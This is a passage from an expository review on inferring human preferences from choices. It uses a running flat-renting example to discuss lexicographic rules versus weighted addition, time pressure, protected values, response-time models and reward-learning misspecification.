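The 54 participants each made 450 choices, 150 each with three, four and five attributes. The time limit was 3 to 5 seconds, but people typically took about 1.5, and 84% of their choices were right. Depending on the number of attributes, 63% to 69% of participants chose mostly as weighers would on conflict trials. Some of these were too accurate to be one-attribute choosers. For the others, the correlation between polarisation and response time averaged 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 with three, four and five attributes,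 each with a standard error of about 0.02. Their response times did depend on the lead in weighted total, so the measurements were sensitive enough to detect a real effect. Confidence fell as polarisation rose, whereas it should rise if people rely on one large difference.

In a second experiment, with 63 people, Atun and colleagues again found no sign that polarisation made people faster. Together, the experiments are good evidence that most people who appeared to be weighing the attributes really were. The experiments are based on a task used by Brusovansky and colleagues, and they also support that group's finding that people can weigh several attributes in a second or two.

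Bergert and Nosofsky had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. Their participants judged which of two insects was more poisonous, and most relied on a single clue. But they had to learn from feedback how useful each clue was, using pairs for which take-the-best and weighing always gave the same answer. They may therefore have learned one good clue and had no reason to look for others. Atun and colleagues displayed the weights and used scores that were easy to compare, which makes weighing easier. People looking for a flat have to work out their own weights, and it's unclear which experiment's participants they resemble more.

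As attributes were added, people chose as weighers would slightly less often, on 62% of conflict trials with three attributes, 57% with four and 56% with five. This fits Pachur's results, but it's weak evidence that anyone changed rules, because people also made more mistakes with more attributes, and mistakes pull the figure towards 50%. Differences between people were larger than this drop and fairly stable. Those who weighed most with three attributes also tended to weigh most with five (correlation 0.59).

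### Whether one-reason choosers are faster

If lexicographic choosers stop after one attribute, they should be quicker than weighers. In Atun and colleagues' experiment, the two groups' typical response times differed by less than a tenth of a second, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But in Banavar and Bansak's political surveys, people classified as using take-the-best were faster than those classified as using weighted addition.

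One likely reason is the amount of reading. The job candidates were shown as short columns of numbers, which people can read almost instantly, so skipping some of them saves little time. The political profiles described six attributes in words. Pachur's experiments fit this explanation, since people who weighed eight attributes took far longer than people who used take-the-best.

The attributes also differed in how often they were enough to decide between the options. In the surveys without ties, the most important attribute always separated the options completely. With random scores from 1 to 9, two candidates are tied or only one point apart on that attribute in about three pairs out of ten. A lexicographic chooser then has to check the next most important attribute or judge a small difference, and both take time.

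Some of the people classified as using take-the-best in the surveys may also have been weighers with one overriding concern. In every pair that differed on that concern, one option would have a large lead, so they could answer quickly. In the job-candidate task, by contrast, everyone had the same weights to follow. Atun and colleagues also had only 17 to 20 lexicographic choosers at each level, so they could have missed a moderate difference in speed.

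Their result is still hard to reconcile with a theory in which everyone has the same mechanism and only the threshold differs. That theory also predicts that on conflict trials a person will be faster when they choose the lexicographic option, because they stopped early. Atun and colleagues found this only in their first experiment, and there only among the lexicographic choosers. They suggest that lexicographic choosers may go through the attributes one by one while weighers consider them together, which would mean that the two groups use different processes.

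The lexicographic choosers don't fit the textbook rule either. They were slower and less confident when the other attributes favoured the other candidate, even after allowing for the size of the gap on the first attribute. They had evidently noticed information that didn't seem to affect their choices. A renter who hurriedly takes the safer flat may likewise know that it's dark and expensive, and feel less sure as a result.

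### What people read and what they use

Records of what people look at leave much of this unsettled, because people often read more than they use. Besides the unnecessary purchases in the stock market games, Bröder and Newell describe a study of judgements from memory in which people could have decided by which option they recognised, but other things they knew influenced half of them.

People also don't always begin with the most important attribute. Bröder and Newell report that, with practice, people in these games searched clues in order of how often each clue led to the right answer overall. This depends on both how reliable the clue is and how often it separates the options. For example, suppose a person guesses whenever a clue doesn't separate the options. A clue that separates only one pair in ten, but is right 90% of the time when it does, leads to the right answer 54% of the time.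 A clue that separates six pairs in ten and is right for 70% of them leads to the right answer 62% of the time. Similarly, a renter in a city where most flats are equally safe may check the rent first even if safety matters more to them.

The evidence that people stop early is better for decisions made from memory. Bröder and Gaissmaier reanalysed response times from several of these experiments and found that people classified as using take-the-best took longer the more clues they had to recall before reaching one that separated the options. The similarity of the options and the difficulty of the choice explained the times less well. However, a low threshold would produce the same pattern, so the result supports early stopping but does not show that people have a separate rule for it.

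Brain recordings can show how people respond to a clue after they look at it. Wichary, Magnuski and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 people as they judged which of two diamonds was more expensive. Participants called up six clues one at a time, from the most reliable to the least, and could stop whenever they liked. The researchers measured the P3, a brain wave that begins roughly a quarter of a second after something appears and is larger when the thing that appeared attracts more attention.

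People looked at 4.7 of the six clues on average, and those who preferred take-the-best didn't look at reliably fewer than those who preferred weighing the clues. But the two groups' brain responses differed in a way that a record of the clues they opened wouldn't show. The P3 was about the same size for each clue in people who mostly weighed the clues, while in people who leaned towards take-the-best it was largest for the first clue and shrank considerably over the later ones.

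The finding fits a third single-mechanism theory, which Wichary and Smolen (2016) had already proposed in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*. They suggest that people always try to compute a weighted sum, and that the brain's arousal system controls how unequal the weights are. At high arousal, the top attribute can outweigh all the others combined, so people make the same choices as they would under the lexicographic rule. In an earlier experiment that they describe, people who had seen distressing pictures searched for less information and paid more attention to the most important attribute.

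The recordings don't prove that theory. Someone who uses take-the-best and has already made up their mind would also lose interest in later clues, so the shrinking response could result from the decision. The study was small and compared different people in one task. To show that the weights become steeper under time pressure, researchers would need to record the same people with and without it.

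### What the dispute changes for preference inference

A lowered threshold misleads a preference learner in the same way as a changed rule. The renter with a threshold of 0.4 takes flat A, so a learner that assumes they read everything will overestimate the safety weight, as it would for someone using the lexicographic rule. Without the deadline, the same renter may have a threshold of 3 and take B with the same weights.

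But the two explanations predict different new choices. Suppose flat A scored 6.5 for safety instead of 7. A hurried renter following the lexicographic rule would still take it. A renter with a threshold of 0.4 would read on, see the rent and take B. A learner that treats hurried people as strictly lexicographic will therefore overestimate how often they accept a bad flat for a tiny gain in safety.

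The network and arousal theories create a harder problem, because in them the situation can change the weights themselves. A renter with steep weights will keep choosing flat A after the deadline is lifted only if the steepness comes from what they value. If stress made the weights steeper, they will level out when the stress passes, and the renter will choose B. A learner could therefore estimate the hurried weights perfectly and still be wrong about what the renter wants when they have time to think. It needs to observe whether the renter still puts safety first without time pressure, which it can do without knowing which theory is right.

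## Priorities that persist when the task changes

Suppose a renter has a month to decide, few attributes to compare and free information, and still chooses the safer flat every time. Task pressure probably doesn't explain the choice, but the renter might still give up some safety for a large enough saving on rent. The priority is more likely to be a value if it also persists when the other attributes are much better, when the loss of safety is very small, when the renter is asked to reconsider, when the question is asked differently, and when a few weeks have passed. Researchers have tested all of these conditions, mostly in separate studies.

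### Values that people say they would never trade

Psychologists call a value protected if the person who holds it says no benefit could justify sacrificing it. Human life, endangered species and old-growth forests are common examples. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that these values are absolute rules about actions, not about their consequences. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) describe some odd answers that this would explain. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would make no difference to any forest.

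Baron and Leshner asked 50 students to judge 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a water system with lead pipes. In 57% of cases, the students said that no benefit could make the action acceptable, a position known as a protected value. When an interviewer asked them to imagine a large enough benefit, they could do so for about half of these cases, but they withdrew the claim in only about a tenth. In a later experiment, one group looked for exceptions to half of the items. The share of protected values among those items fell from 48% to 34%, while the share among the other items hardly changed.

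Many of the exceptions don't contradict a strict priority. In that later experiment, people looked for exceptions to 51 protected values and gave up 17 of them. They kept another 16 despite having thought of an exception, but in 11 of these the exception was a trade of like for like, such as sacrificing some lives to save more. A lexicographic rule that puts lives first allows this but forbids trading lives for something else. People described trading a protected value for something different in only 9 of the 51 cases.

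The next test used small probabilities. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits ranged from lower costs for US farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. People rated each combination of benefit and harm at different probabilities, then marked the statements they agreed with. They counted as having a protected value if they said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

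| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If the benefit is worth B, the harm costs H and the chance of harm is *p*, a person who weighs the two should approve when

B > *p*H, or H/B < 1/*p*

Someone who approves when the chance of harm is 1 in 10 million but refuses when it is 1 in 100,000 treats the harm as between 100,000 and 10 million times as important as the benefit. That is an extreme trade-off, but it isn't a strict priority, because a person with a strict priority should refuse at every probability above zero.

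But even at the lowest risk, people with a protected value refused in 57% of cases. Some of them may have objected to genetic engineering itself. Baron and Leshner also point out that people who approved may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero, so their approval would be compatible with a strict priority.

Another experiment therefore also varied the amount of harm, from 1 to 125 occurrences, such as dolphin deaths in tuna nets. People accepted less risk as the amount rose, even for protected values, although an absolute rule shouldn't depend on the amount. But the questionnaire didn't let anyone rate a worse case as more acceptable than a milder one, so careless answers could only make people look more sensitive to the amount.

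People kept two-thirds of the protected values they reconsidered in the later experiment, so Baron and Leshner's description of such values as "strong opinions, weakly held" fits only the people who gave way. Baron and Leshner also note that people break their protected values in daily life and may feel guilty about it. A single choice that violates a priority therefore doesn't show that the person rejects it.

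### People who never trade in surveys

In 2006, Kjartan Sælensminde considered three possible reasons why some survey respondents always choose the option that is best on one attribute. They may be simplifying the task, the offers may cover too narrow a range, or they may really be unwilling to trade that attribute for others.

Killi and colleagues looked for signs of each in three surveys of Norwegian travellers. Respondents answered several sequences of six or nine choices, with some attributes changing between sequences. In any one sequence, between 21% and 41% of people chose by a single attribute throughout, but far fewer did so consistently across sequences.

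| | First sequence | Second | Third | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car commuters who always took the faster trip | 22% | 19% | 17% | 8.3% |
| Oslo travellers who always took the cheaper trip | 24% | 14% | 14% | 5.8% |

If people showed these patterns independently in each sequence, fewer than 1% would show the same one in all three. A minority therefore has some stable priority. But about half of the commuters who always took the faster trip in the third sequence had not always done so in the other two, which is hard to explain if they strictly prioritized speed.

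The offers themselves can explain much of the pattern, as in Hess and colleagues' example of the two trains. In one pair of trips from the commuter survey, the faster trip saved six minutes and cost 46 cents more, or €4.60 per hour saved, ignoring the traffic information that came with each trip. If every offer is like this one, a commuter who always picks the faster trip will seem never to trade time for money, even if they would gladly take the slower trip to save €5.

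Killi and colleagues conclude that most of the one-attribute answers came from steep preferences combined with a narrow range of offers. People with higher incomes were more likely to always take the faster trip, and those with lower incomes were more likely to always take the cheapest public transport. Among commuters, 77% of one-attribute answers came from people who had earlier called the range of that attribute "very important", compared with 42% among those who traded. But people taking a shortcut would also use the attribute that matters most to them, so neither result rules out simplification. One-attribute answers didn't become more common as the surveys went on, as they should have if people were getting tired, and this is better evidence against simplification.

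A more direct test is to keep improving the offer. In *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, Cairns and van der Pol (2004) adjusted the trade-offs based on each person's previous answer, to see whether people who didn't trade had a truly dominant preference or just hadn't seen a good enough offer. According to Killi and colleagues, several studies of this kind suggest that more people trade when the compensation is larger. The test can show that a person's priority isn't strict if they eventually accept, but it can't prove that a priority is strict, even if they refuse every offer.

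### Habits that outlast their cause

Habit can produce the same results as a strict priority in both of the tests proposed for flats A and B. A renter who is used to choosing on safety alone will still take A when the deadline is lifted or when B becomes much better on rent and light.

Such habits can be hard to break. In Bröder and Schiffer's 2006 experiment, most people kept their practised rule after the payoffs changed. Bröder and Newell report that a hint about the change helped only marginally, as did moving people to a similar but different task. Personal values can't explain this persistence, because the game had correct answers and people lost money by not adapting. The habit of weighing everything persisted slightly more than the habit of using take-the-best, so a person who always weighs the attributes may also be following a routine.

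The learning model that Rieskamp applied to this experiment may explain why habits last. Suppose a person's expectancies for two rules are 15 and 3, measured in successful choices. The person will need at least 12 successes with the less familiar rule before the expectancies are equal. At first they use that rule only one time in six, and each success with the familiar rule increases its lead. If both rules work equally well, the model predicts that the share of choices made with each will stay the same on average. A renter who is happy enough in a series of safe, dark flats therefore has little reason to start weighing rent and light.

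One way to test for habit is to make the person look at what they have been ignoring. In Banavar and Bansak's survey, people who rated both options before choosing were less likely to use take-the-best. A renter who chooses by habit might change their mind after rating each flat's rent and light, but a renter with a strict priority would not.

### Trade-offs that hurt

Some people choose by one attribute because comparing it with the others is upsetting. Mary Frances Luce, working with Bettman and Payne, found in three experiments reported in 1997 that as decisions became more distressing, people processed more information but were also more inclined to compare the options on one attribute at a time. This is a problem for the effort-saving theory, which links one-attribute comparisons with less work. People seemed to want to choose well while avoiding the pain of weighing one loss against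 another. The same researchers reported in 1999 that people choosing between quality and price favoured quality more when giving it up was more distressing.

A parent looking for a flat might read every listing carefully, take as long as they need and still choose on safety alone, because they can't bear to put a price on their child's safety. Removing the deadline wouldn't change their choice, and a better offer on rent might only make choosing more upsetting. Yet the same parent might be content in flat B if somebody else had chosen it. Their reluctance would then be about making the trade themselves, and they could still weigh safety against other features in the ordinary way when judging the two flats.

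Baron and Leshner's results also suggest a dislike of trade-offs. They asked people which of two government programmes they would cut if they had to choose. When both programmes involved protected values, people said in 34% of cases that it would be morally wrong to cut one to save the other, compared with 15% for ordinary values. They were also more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided (23% compared with 12%). Discomfort had a less clear effect on how they resolved the conflicts, as they gave one programme priority in 53% of protected cases and 57% of ordinary ones.

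Whether a preference learner should respect such reluctance depends on how it defines what is good for the person. It has to account for the reluctance to predict what they will choose. But if it is predicting which flat they would be happy living in, it may need to ask about the flats without making the person choose one.

### Whether there is a settled value to find

All these tests assume that people have a value before anyone asks about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 review that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the way of asking helps determine the answer.

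Slovic, Tversky and Shmuel Sattath had published a well-known example in 1988. They described two road safety programmes, one expected to leave 500 deaths a year at a cost of $55 million and the other 570 deaths at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other people did a matching task, in which they saw three of the four numbers and filled in the fourth to make the programmes equally good. Someone who filled in $30 million as the cost of the first programme, for example, would prefer the second if the first cost $55 million. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

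The more expensive programme prevents 70 more deaths for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per death prevented. Most people therefore valued a life at more than this when choosing and at less when matching. Slovic and colleagues called this the prominence effect, meaning that the most important attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching. They argued that an advantage on the most important attribute gives people an easy reason to choose an option, while matching makes them think about amounts.

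The same gap could appear in the flat example. By the renter's usual weights, flat A would need a rent score of about 9.7 to be as good as flat B. The renter might give that answer in a matching task and still choose A when its rent score is only 2, even with no deadline and very little to read. The priority for safety would then persist across task conditions but depend on the renter being asked to choose. A preference learner given only choices would not detect that dependence.

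The order of questions can also matter. In Baron and Leshner's experiment on amounts of harm, people accepted harms to their protected values 36% of the time if they made those decisions first, but 18% if they had already stated their values. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reports that judgements of how much a good is worth also depend on irrelevant factors, such as what it costs to provide.

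Baron and Leshner compare constructed values with concepts, which people also form by thinking and can form well or badly. On this view, constructed values aren't necessarily arbitrary, and a priority that someone reaches after careful thought can be a real value even if they didn't hold it an hour earlier.

One reply to Slovic's view is that choices become more coherent with practice. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 people in the UK and Germany choose from 15 menus of money lotteries, five times each, without feedback. By the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a single ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first. About a quarter were coherent across all 75 decisions, if the analysis allowed for indifference between some lotteries. These people might choose different lotteries at different times without any change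 in what they valued.

The improvement is evidence that early inconsistency partly reflects inexperience. It doesn't show that practice uncovered an existing value, because people may have settled on a ranking or a shortcut during the experiment. Someone who always takes the lottery with the largest top prize, and breaks ties in a fixed way, also has a single coherent ranking. People decided faster in later rounds, which fits both a shortcut and growing familiarity with the lotteries.

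Coherence in an experiment may also be a poor guide to coherence elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared 1,055 shoppers' supermarket purchases over two years with their decisions in an investment task. They measured how closely each set of choices fitted some stable set of preferences and found no correlation between the two scores. The supermarket data are noisier because seasons and discounts affect what people buy, and this noise would partly hide any real relationship. But among 302 other shoppers, scores on three experimental tasks were moderately correlated, so some people do seem to be consistently more coherent than others within one kind of setting.

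### The same dilemma on ten days

If a priority is a value, the person should still hold it next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their larger study, they analysed answers from 52 people, who answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and number of elderly dependents. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in varying layouts.

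People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time for the three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Much of this looks like ordinary error or indifference. People changed their answers more often when the two patients scored similarly under that person's own estimated weights (stability had a correlation of 0.43 with the difference in scores). They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste probably wasn't the cause. Given how much people varied, two of a person's answers to the same controversial pair would match about 80% of the time. Clayton and colleagues found a 77% match when they repeated survey questions within moments. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign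 that people's values changed over two weeks.

Someone with a strict priority should find few of these choices close. If waiting time always comes first, a patient who has waited seven years gets the kidney ahead of one who has waited five, regardless of any other differences between them. For each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer. They may have had strict priorities, but giving some features much more weight than others would produce equally stable answers.

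Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often the models predicted the same choice between new pairs of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of different people. The researchers then simulated people who always followed a lexicographic rule, with waiting time first. Models of these simulated people agreed only 89% of the time across sessions, because 60 answers aren't enough to identify the rule exactly.

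Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that real people changed how they decided between sessions. But the simulated people never made mistakes, and a real person with a fixed rule and some random error would also score below 89%. A fairer comparison would give the simulated people a realistic error rate. The small difference between 80% and 73% is also misleading, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each and so were less accurate.

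This instability makes weights harder to learn. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls are the most informative about exactly where a person switches from one choice to the other, but people also change their answers to these questions most often. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) considers systems that choose each question based on earlier answers. It concludes that the value of these systems depends on how much people's answers vary and on whether the system's assumptions about moral preferences are right.

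Language models can make moral preferences look more settled than they are. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave similar dilemmas to several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. The models also rarely expressed indecision, even when a coin toss was an option. Training them on a small number of human decisions made indecision more common, but their uncertainty still didn't fully match people's.

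## How a preference learner can separate values from task effects

However many choices a learner observes, they can't show by themselves what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do. They split behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, gives the worth of each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns the reward function into behaviour, so it includes the person's decision rule and all their biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour, the observer has to find a planner and a reward function for which

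p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. One such planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

Suppose a renter always takes the safer flat. They may value safety and choose well, value danger and always choose badly, or value nothing and take the safer flat by reflex. All three explanations fit every choice the renter makes.

Scientists often choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Absurd explanations can be short by this measure, since a program that describes a person as acting purely by reflex needs little more than a list of what the person does. The conjecture is that realistic explanations are longer, because they also have to specify the strength of each bias,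 for example that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if that conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't identify what a person wants, because every realistic explanation has an about equally simple counterpart in which the person wants the opposite and acts against that desire.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or decision-making that can't be learned from observation. It is easy to rule out the explanation that a renter seeks danger, but harder to choose between two sensible explanations.

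### Two rules that never disagree

Even a learner that considers only weighted addition and the lexicographic rule may be unable to tell which one a person is using. Suppose safety, rent and light are yes-or-no attributes with weights of 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones, so, as in Şimşek's example, both rules lead to the same choice in all 28 possible pairs of flats. If the renter switched rules under a deadline, their choices would stay the same.

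A wider range of rents separates the rules. If rent scores run from 0 to 3, an unsafe flat can total 6 on rent alone. Someone using weighted addition takes it over a safe flat with high rent and poor light, which totals 4, while someone using the lexicographic rule doesn't. If the unsafe flat leads by *r* points on rent and *l* on light, the two rules disagree whenever

2r + l > 4

With a safety weight of 40 instead of 4, the lead on rent alone would have to exceed 20 points.

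### Sharing values across conditions

A learner can assume that deadlines, long lists and awkward layouts change which decision rules people use or how consistently they choose, but not what they value. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is often plausible, since few people stop caring about light because a website gives them ten seconds to choose.

The assumption leads to a mixture model in which all conditions share one set of weights. With two rules, the probability of choosing flat A under condition *c* is

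P(A | c) = λ<sub>c</sub> L(A) + (1 − λ<sub>c</sub>) / (1 + exp(−β<sub>c</sub>(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)))

Here λ<sub>c</sub> is the probability of using the lexicographic rule in condition c, and L(A) is the probability that someone using that rule chooses A. The weighted totals V use the same weights in every condition, but choice consistency β<sub>c</sub> can vary.

Suppose a renter makes 100 choices between flats like A and B without a deadline and takes the safer one 9 times. Under a deadline, they take it 64 times out of 100. To keep the arithmetic short, let β be 1 throughout, let rent and light keep their 3-to-2 ratio, and assume that the renter weighs everything when unhurried and never slips when using the lexicographic rule. The unhurried choices then give a safety weight of 0.5, and the hurried ones give

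0.64 = λ + 0.09(1 − λ)

so λ is about 0.6. The renter used the lexicographic rule for roughly 60% of their hurried choices.

A learner that pools all 200 choices and assumes the renter always used weighted addition gets a safety weight of 0.76. It would recommend a flat that is one point safer over one that is three points better on both rent and light, even though the second flat is better by one point under the renter's own weights.

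Extra errors can't explain choosing the safer flat more than 50% of the time. But a safety weight that rises to 0.94 under the deadline would explain the hurried choices just as well as a change of rule would. To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher can keep the deadline and the scores for rent and light the same and vary how much safer flat A is.

| Flat A's lead on safety | Chooses A, if the deadline raised the safety weight | Chooses A, if the deadline brought in the lexicographic rule |
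|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 43% | 63% |
| 1 point | 64% | 64% |
| 3 points | 92% | 69% |

The size of the lead matters much less to someone who often decides on safety alone. Improving flat B would have been a poor test here, because even if B scored 10 on both rent and light, the two explanations would predict 61% and 62%.

### When the conditions change the values

The shared-values assumption fails if a deadline changes what the options are worth. A renter whose lease ends tomorrow has good reason to care more about the moving date. A countdown on a listing may also suggest that other people want the flat, which is evidence about its quality.

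Weights can change even when a person's ultimate aims don't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that people choose partly for anticipated consequences, such as how well a car will age. A renter may put safety first because they walk home late at night, then care much less about it after buying a car. According to the paper, a standard learner can confuse such means with ends and become severely misaligned. In the renter's case, it would keep spending money on safety that no longer served a purpose.

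People also learn between choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning to act well, and gives general guarantees under assumptions such as Boltzmann rationality, the pattern of error in the Bradley-Terry model. But the paper acknowledges that its analysis leaves out the limits of human thinking. If a renter makes all their hurried choices in the first week and all their unhurried ones in the last, the difference may reflect what they have learned about flats. Alternating hurried and unhurried choices would prevent this.

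Finally, people often choose their own conditions. Renters who care about only one thing may spend less time looking, so their hurried choices would reflect a real priority. Assigning deadlines at random, or comparing the same person's choices with and without a deadline, can address this problem. Stress is harder to handle. If it makes someone's weights more unequal for an hour, as Wichary and Smolen's theory implies, the learner needs a rule for whether those temporary weights count as the person's values.

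### What a wrong model of the chooser costs

The 0.76 in the example came from using the wrong model of how the renter decides. Uneven attention can cause worse errors. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who notice some differences between options more easily than others. Two options may be hard to compare because they are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in value.

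Suppose a renter's best option is flat G, followed by H and then K. G's advantages are hard to find in a long description, while H's advantage over K is obvious from the photographs. The renter sees each pair 100 times.

| Pair | Choices of the better flat |
|---|---|
| G or H | 55 |
| G or K | 55 |
| H or K | 73 |

G wins 110 of its 200 comparisons and H wins 118 of its 200. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total wins, so it puts H first, even though the renter usually chooses G over either rival. Xing proves that such reversals can happen and that no other analysis of the choices would fix them. Many combinations of values, attention and default tendencies produce the same choice probabilities.

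Xing also gives a test for whether one scale of value could explain a set of choices. If it could, the log odds of the choices, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of choosing the first option over the second, should add up to zero around any loop of options. For G over H, H over K and K over G, they add up to about 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.0, so no single scale fits. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from language models, Xing found larger violations of this rule than chance would explain.

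The test can also expose the lexicographic rule. Suppose three flats score 8, 7 and 6 for safety. A renter who decides on safety alone but errs 10% of the time will take the safer flat 90% of the time, whichever pair is offered. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the two closer pairs adds their differences in value, so it predicts 99% for the flats scoring 8 and 6.

Small errors in a learner's model don't always cause large errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they can in contrived cases, but also that under certain conditions

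expected squared error in values ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

The constant *c* must be above zero, meaning that changing the values always makes enough difference to the predicted choices. In tests on simple grid worlds and a moon-landing game, small modelling errors did little harm when these conditions were likely to hold. The lexicographic rule doesn't meet them, because raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change the predicted choices of someone who already decides by safety. This makes *c* zero, so the guarantee no longer applies.

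The learner also needs to model the right kind of error. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a learner inferred values far less accurately when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it modelled the person's irrationality correctly. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot concludes that a shopper values flashy packaging because it doesn't realise the shopper can't judge a cheaper product on its merits. A learner makes the same kind of mistake if it thinks a renter compared eighty flats when the renter had filtered out seventy before comparing the rest.

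### Discarding choices made under poor conditions

The simplest remedy is to ignore the hurried choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) develops a general version of this idea for economics. It describes each choice by the options and by its "ancillary conditions", such as a deadline or the order of a list. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. A renter who chooses flat A over flat B when hurried, but B over A when unhurried, has no unambiguous preference between them. An analyst can then discard some of the conflicting choices if there is evidence, apart from the choices themselves, that the person misunderstood or overlooked something.

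In the example with 200 choices, the unhurried half gives a safety weight of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.05. Discarding the hurried half doesn't make this estimate less precise, because any share of safer choices from 9% upwards in that half fits the same weight with a different λ. Hurried choices help estimate the weights only when the flats vary enough to identify the rule as well.

Discarding requires unhurried choices, and an app that people use only on the train may have none. It also requires a reason to distrust some choices, and that reason can't depend on the values being inferred. Records showing that the renter chose without opening the rent figures would be a good reason, but a belief that renters ought to care more about light would not. The word "never" is also too strict for people who make mistakes, because one slip in a hundred choices would leave the two flats unranked.

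### Using response times

Response times are cheap to collect. As *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out, even experiments that weren't designed to study them usually have time stamps. Most methods rely on the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence drifts towards the better option until it reaches a boundary. If μ is the difference in value and *a* is the distance to the boundary, then

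P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

average time = (a / μ) × tanh(aμ)

leaving out the time needed for reading and clicking. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains, and the choices reveal only the product of *a* and μ. The times separate them. Suppose a deadline raises the error rate for flats A and B from 9% to 30%. If the renter has become less cautious and lowered the boundary, their average time should fall by more than four-fifths. If the difference in value has shrunk, it should rise by a third.

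A preference learner can separate values from task effects only if it allows the boundary to change. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how choices and response times together can identify a group's average preference when choices alone can't, but it assumes everyone has the same boundary. A mixture of hurried and unhurried people would violate that assumption.

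Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, need fewer assumptions. They start from the problem that choosing B more often than A doesn't prove a preference for B. The renter may slightly favour B on most days and strongly favour A on a few, so that A is better on average. But strong preferences lead to fast choices, so the times can rule this out. Let *p* be the share of choices that go to B, and let F<sub>A</sub>(t) and F<sub>B</sub>(t) be the shares of the A choices and the B choices made within time *t*. The renter's choices reveal that B is at least as good if

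(1 − p) F<sub>A</sub>(t) ≤ p F<sub>B</sub>(t) for every t

In other words, among the choices made within any cut-off time, B is chosen at least as often as A. Suppose the renter chooses B 70 times out of 100, but chooses A in 20 of the 30 choices made within two seconds. The criterion then can't determine which option the renter prefers.

If errors are symmetric, the learner can use response times to rank flats that the renter never compared directly. A renter who chooses C over D slowly but C over E quickly probably prefers D to E.

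However, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' central assumption, that a fast choice is a sign of a large difference in value, makes shortcuts hard to detect. A renter may also choose quickly because they read only the safety score. If they take A 64 times out of 100, and mostly do so quickly, A is ahead at every cut-off, so the criterion favours A and the shortcut looks like a strong preference. In Banavar and Bansak's surveys, people classified as using take-the-best were faster than those who weighed everything.

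Measures of attention have the same problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, recorded the eye movements of 30 students as they chose between real mobile phone contracts described by six attributes. Their best model, which combined choices, times and attention, predicted 82% of the held-out test choices, about 11 percentage points more than a model that used choices alone. But it treats time spent looking at an attribute as a sign of importance, so anything that draws the eye will seem to matter. It also assumes that everyone adds up the value of the attributes. One group of students seemed to decide almost entirely on the monthly fee, and the model can't show whether they cared mostly about the fee or were taking a shortcut. Its accuracy can't show this either, because students who used a shortcut in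 the training choices probably used it in the test choices too.

### Letting people revise their choices

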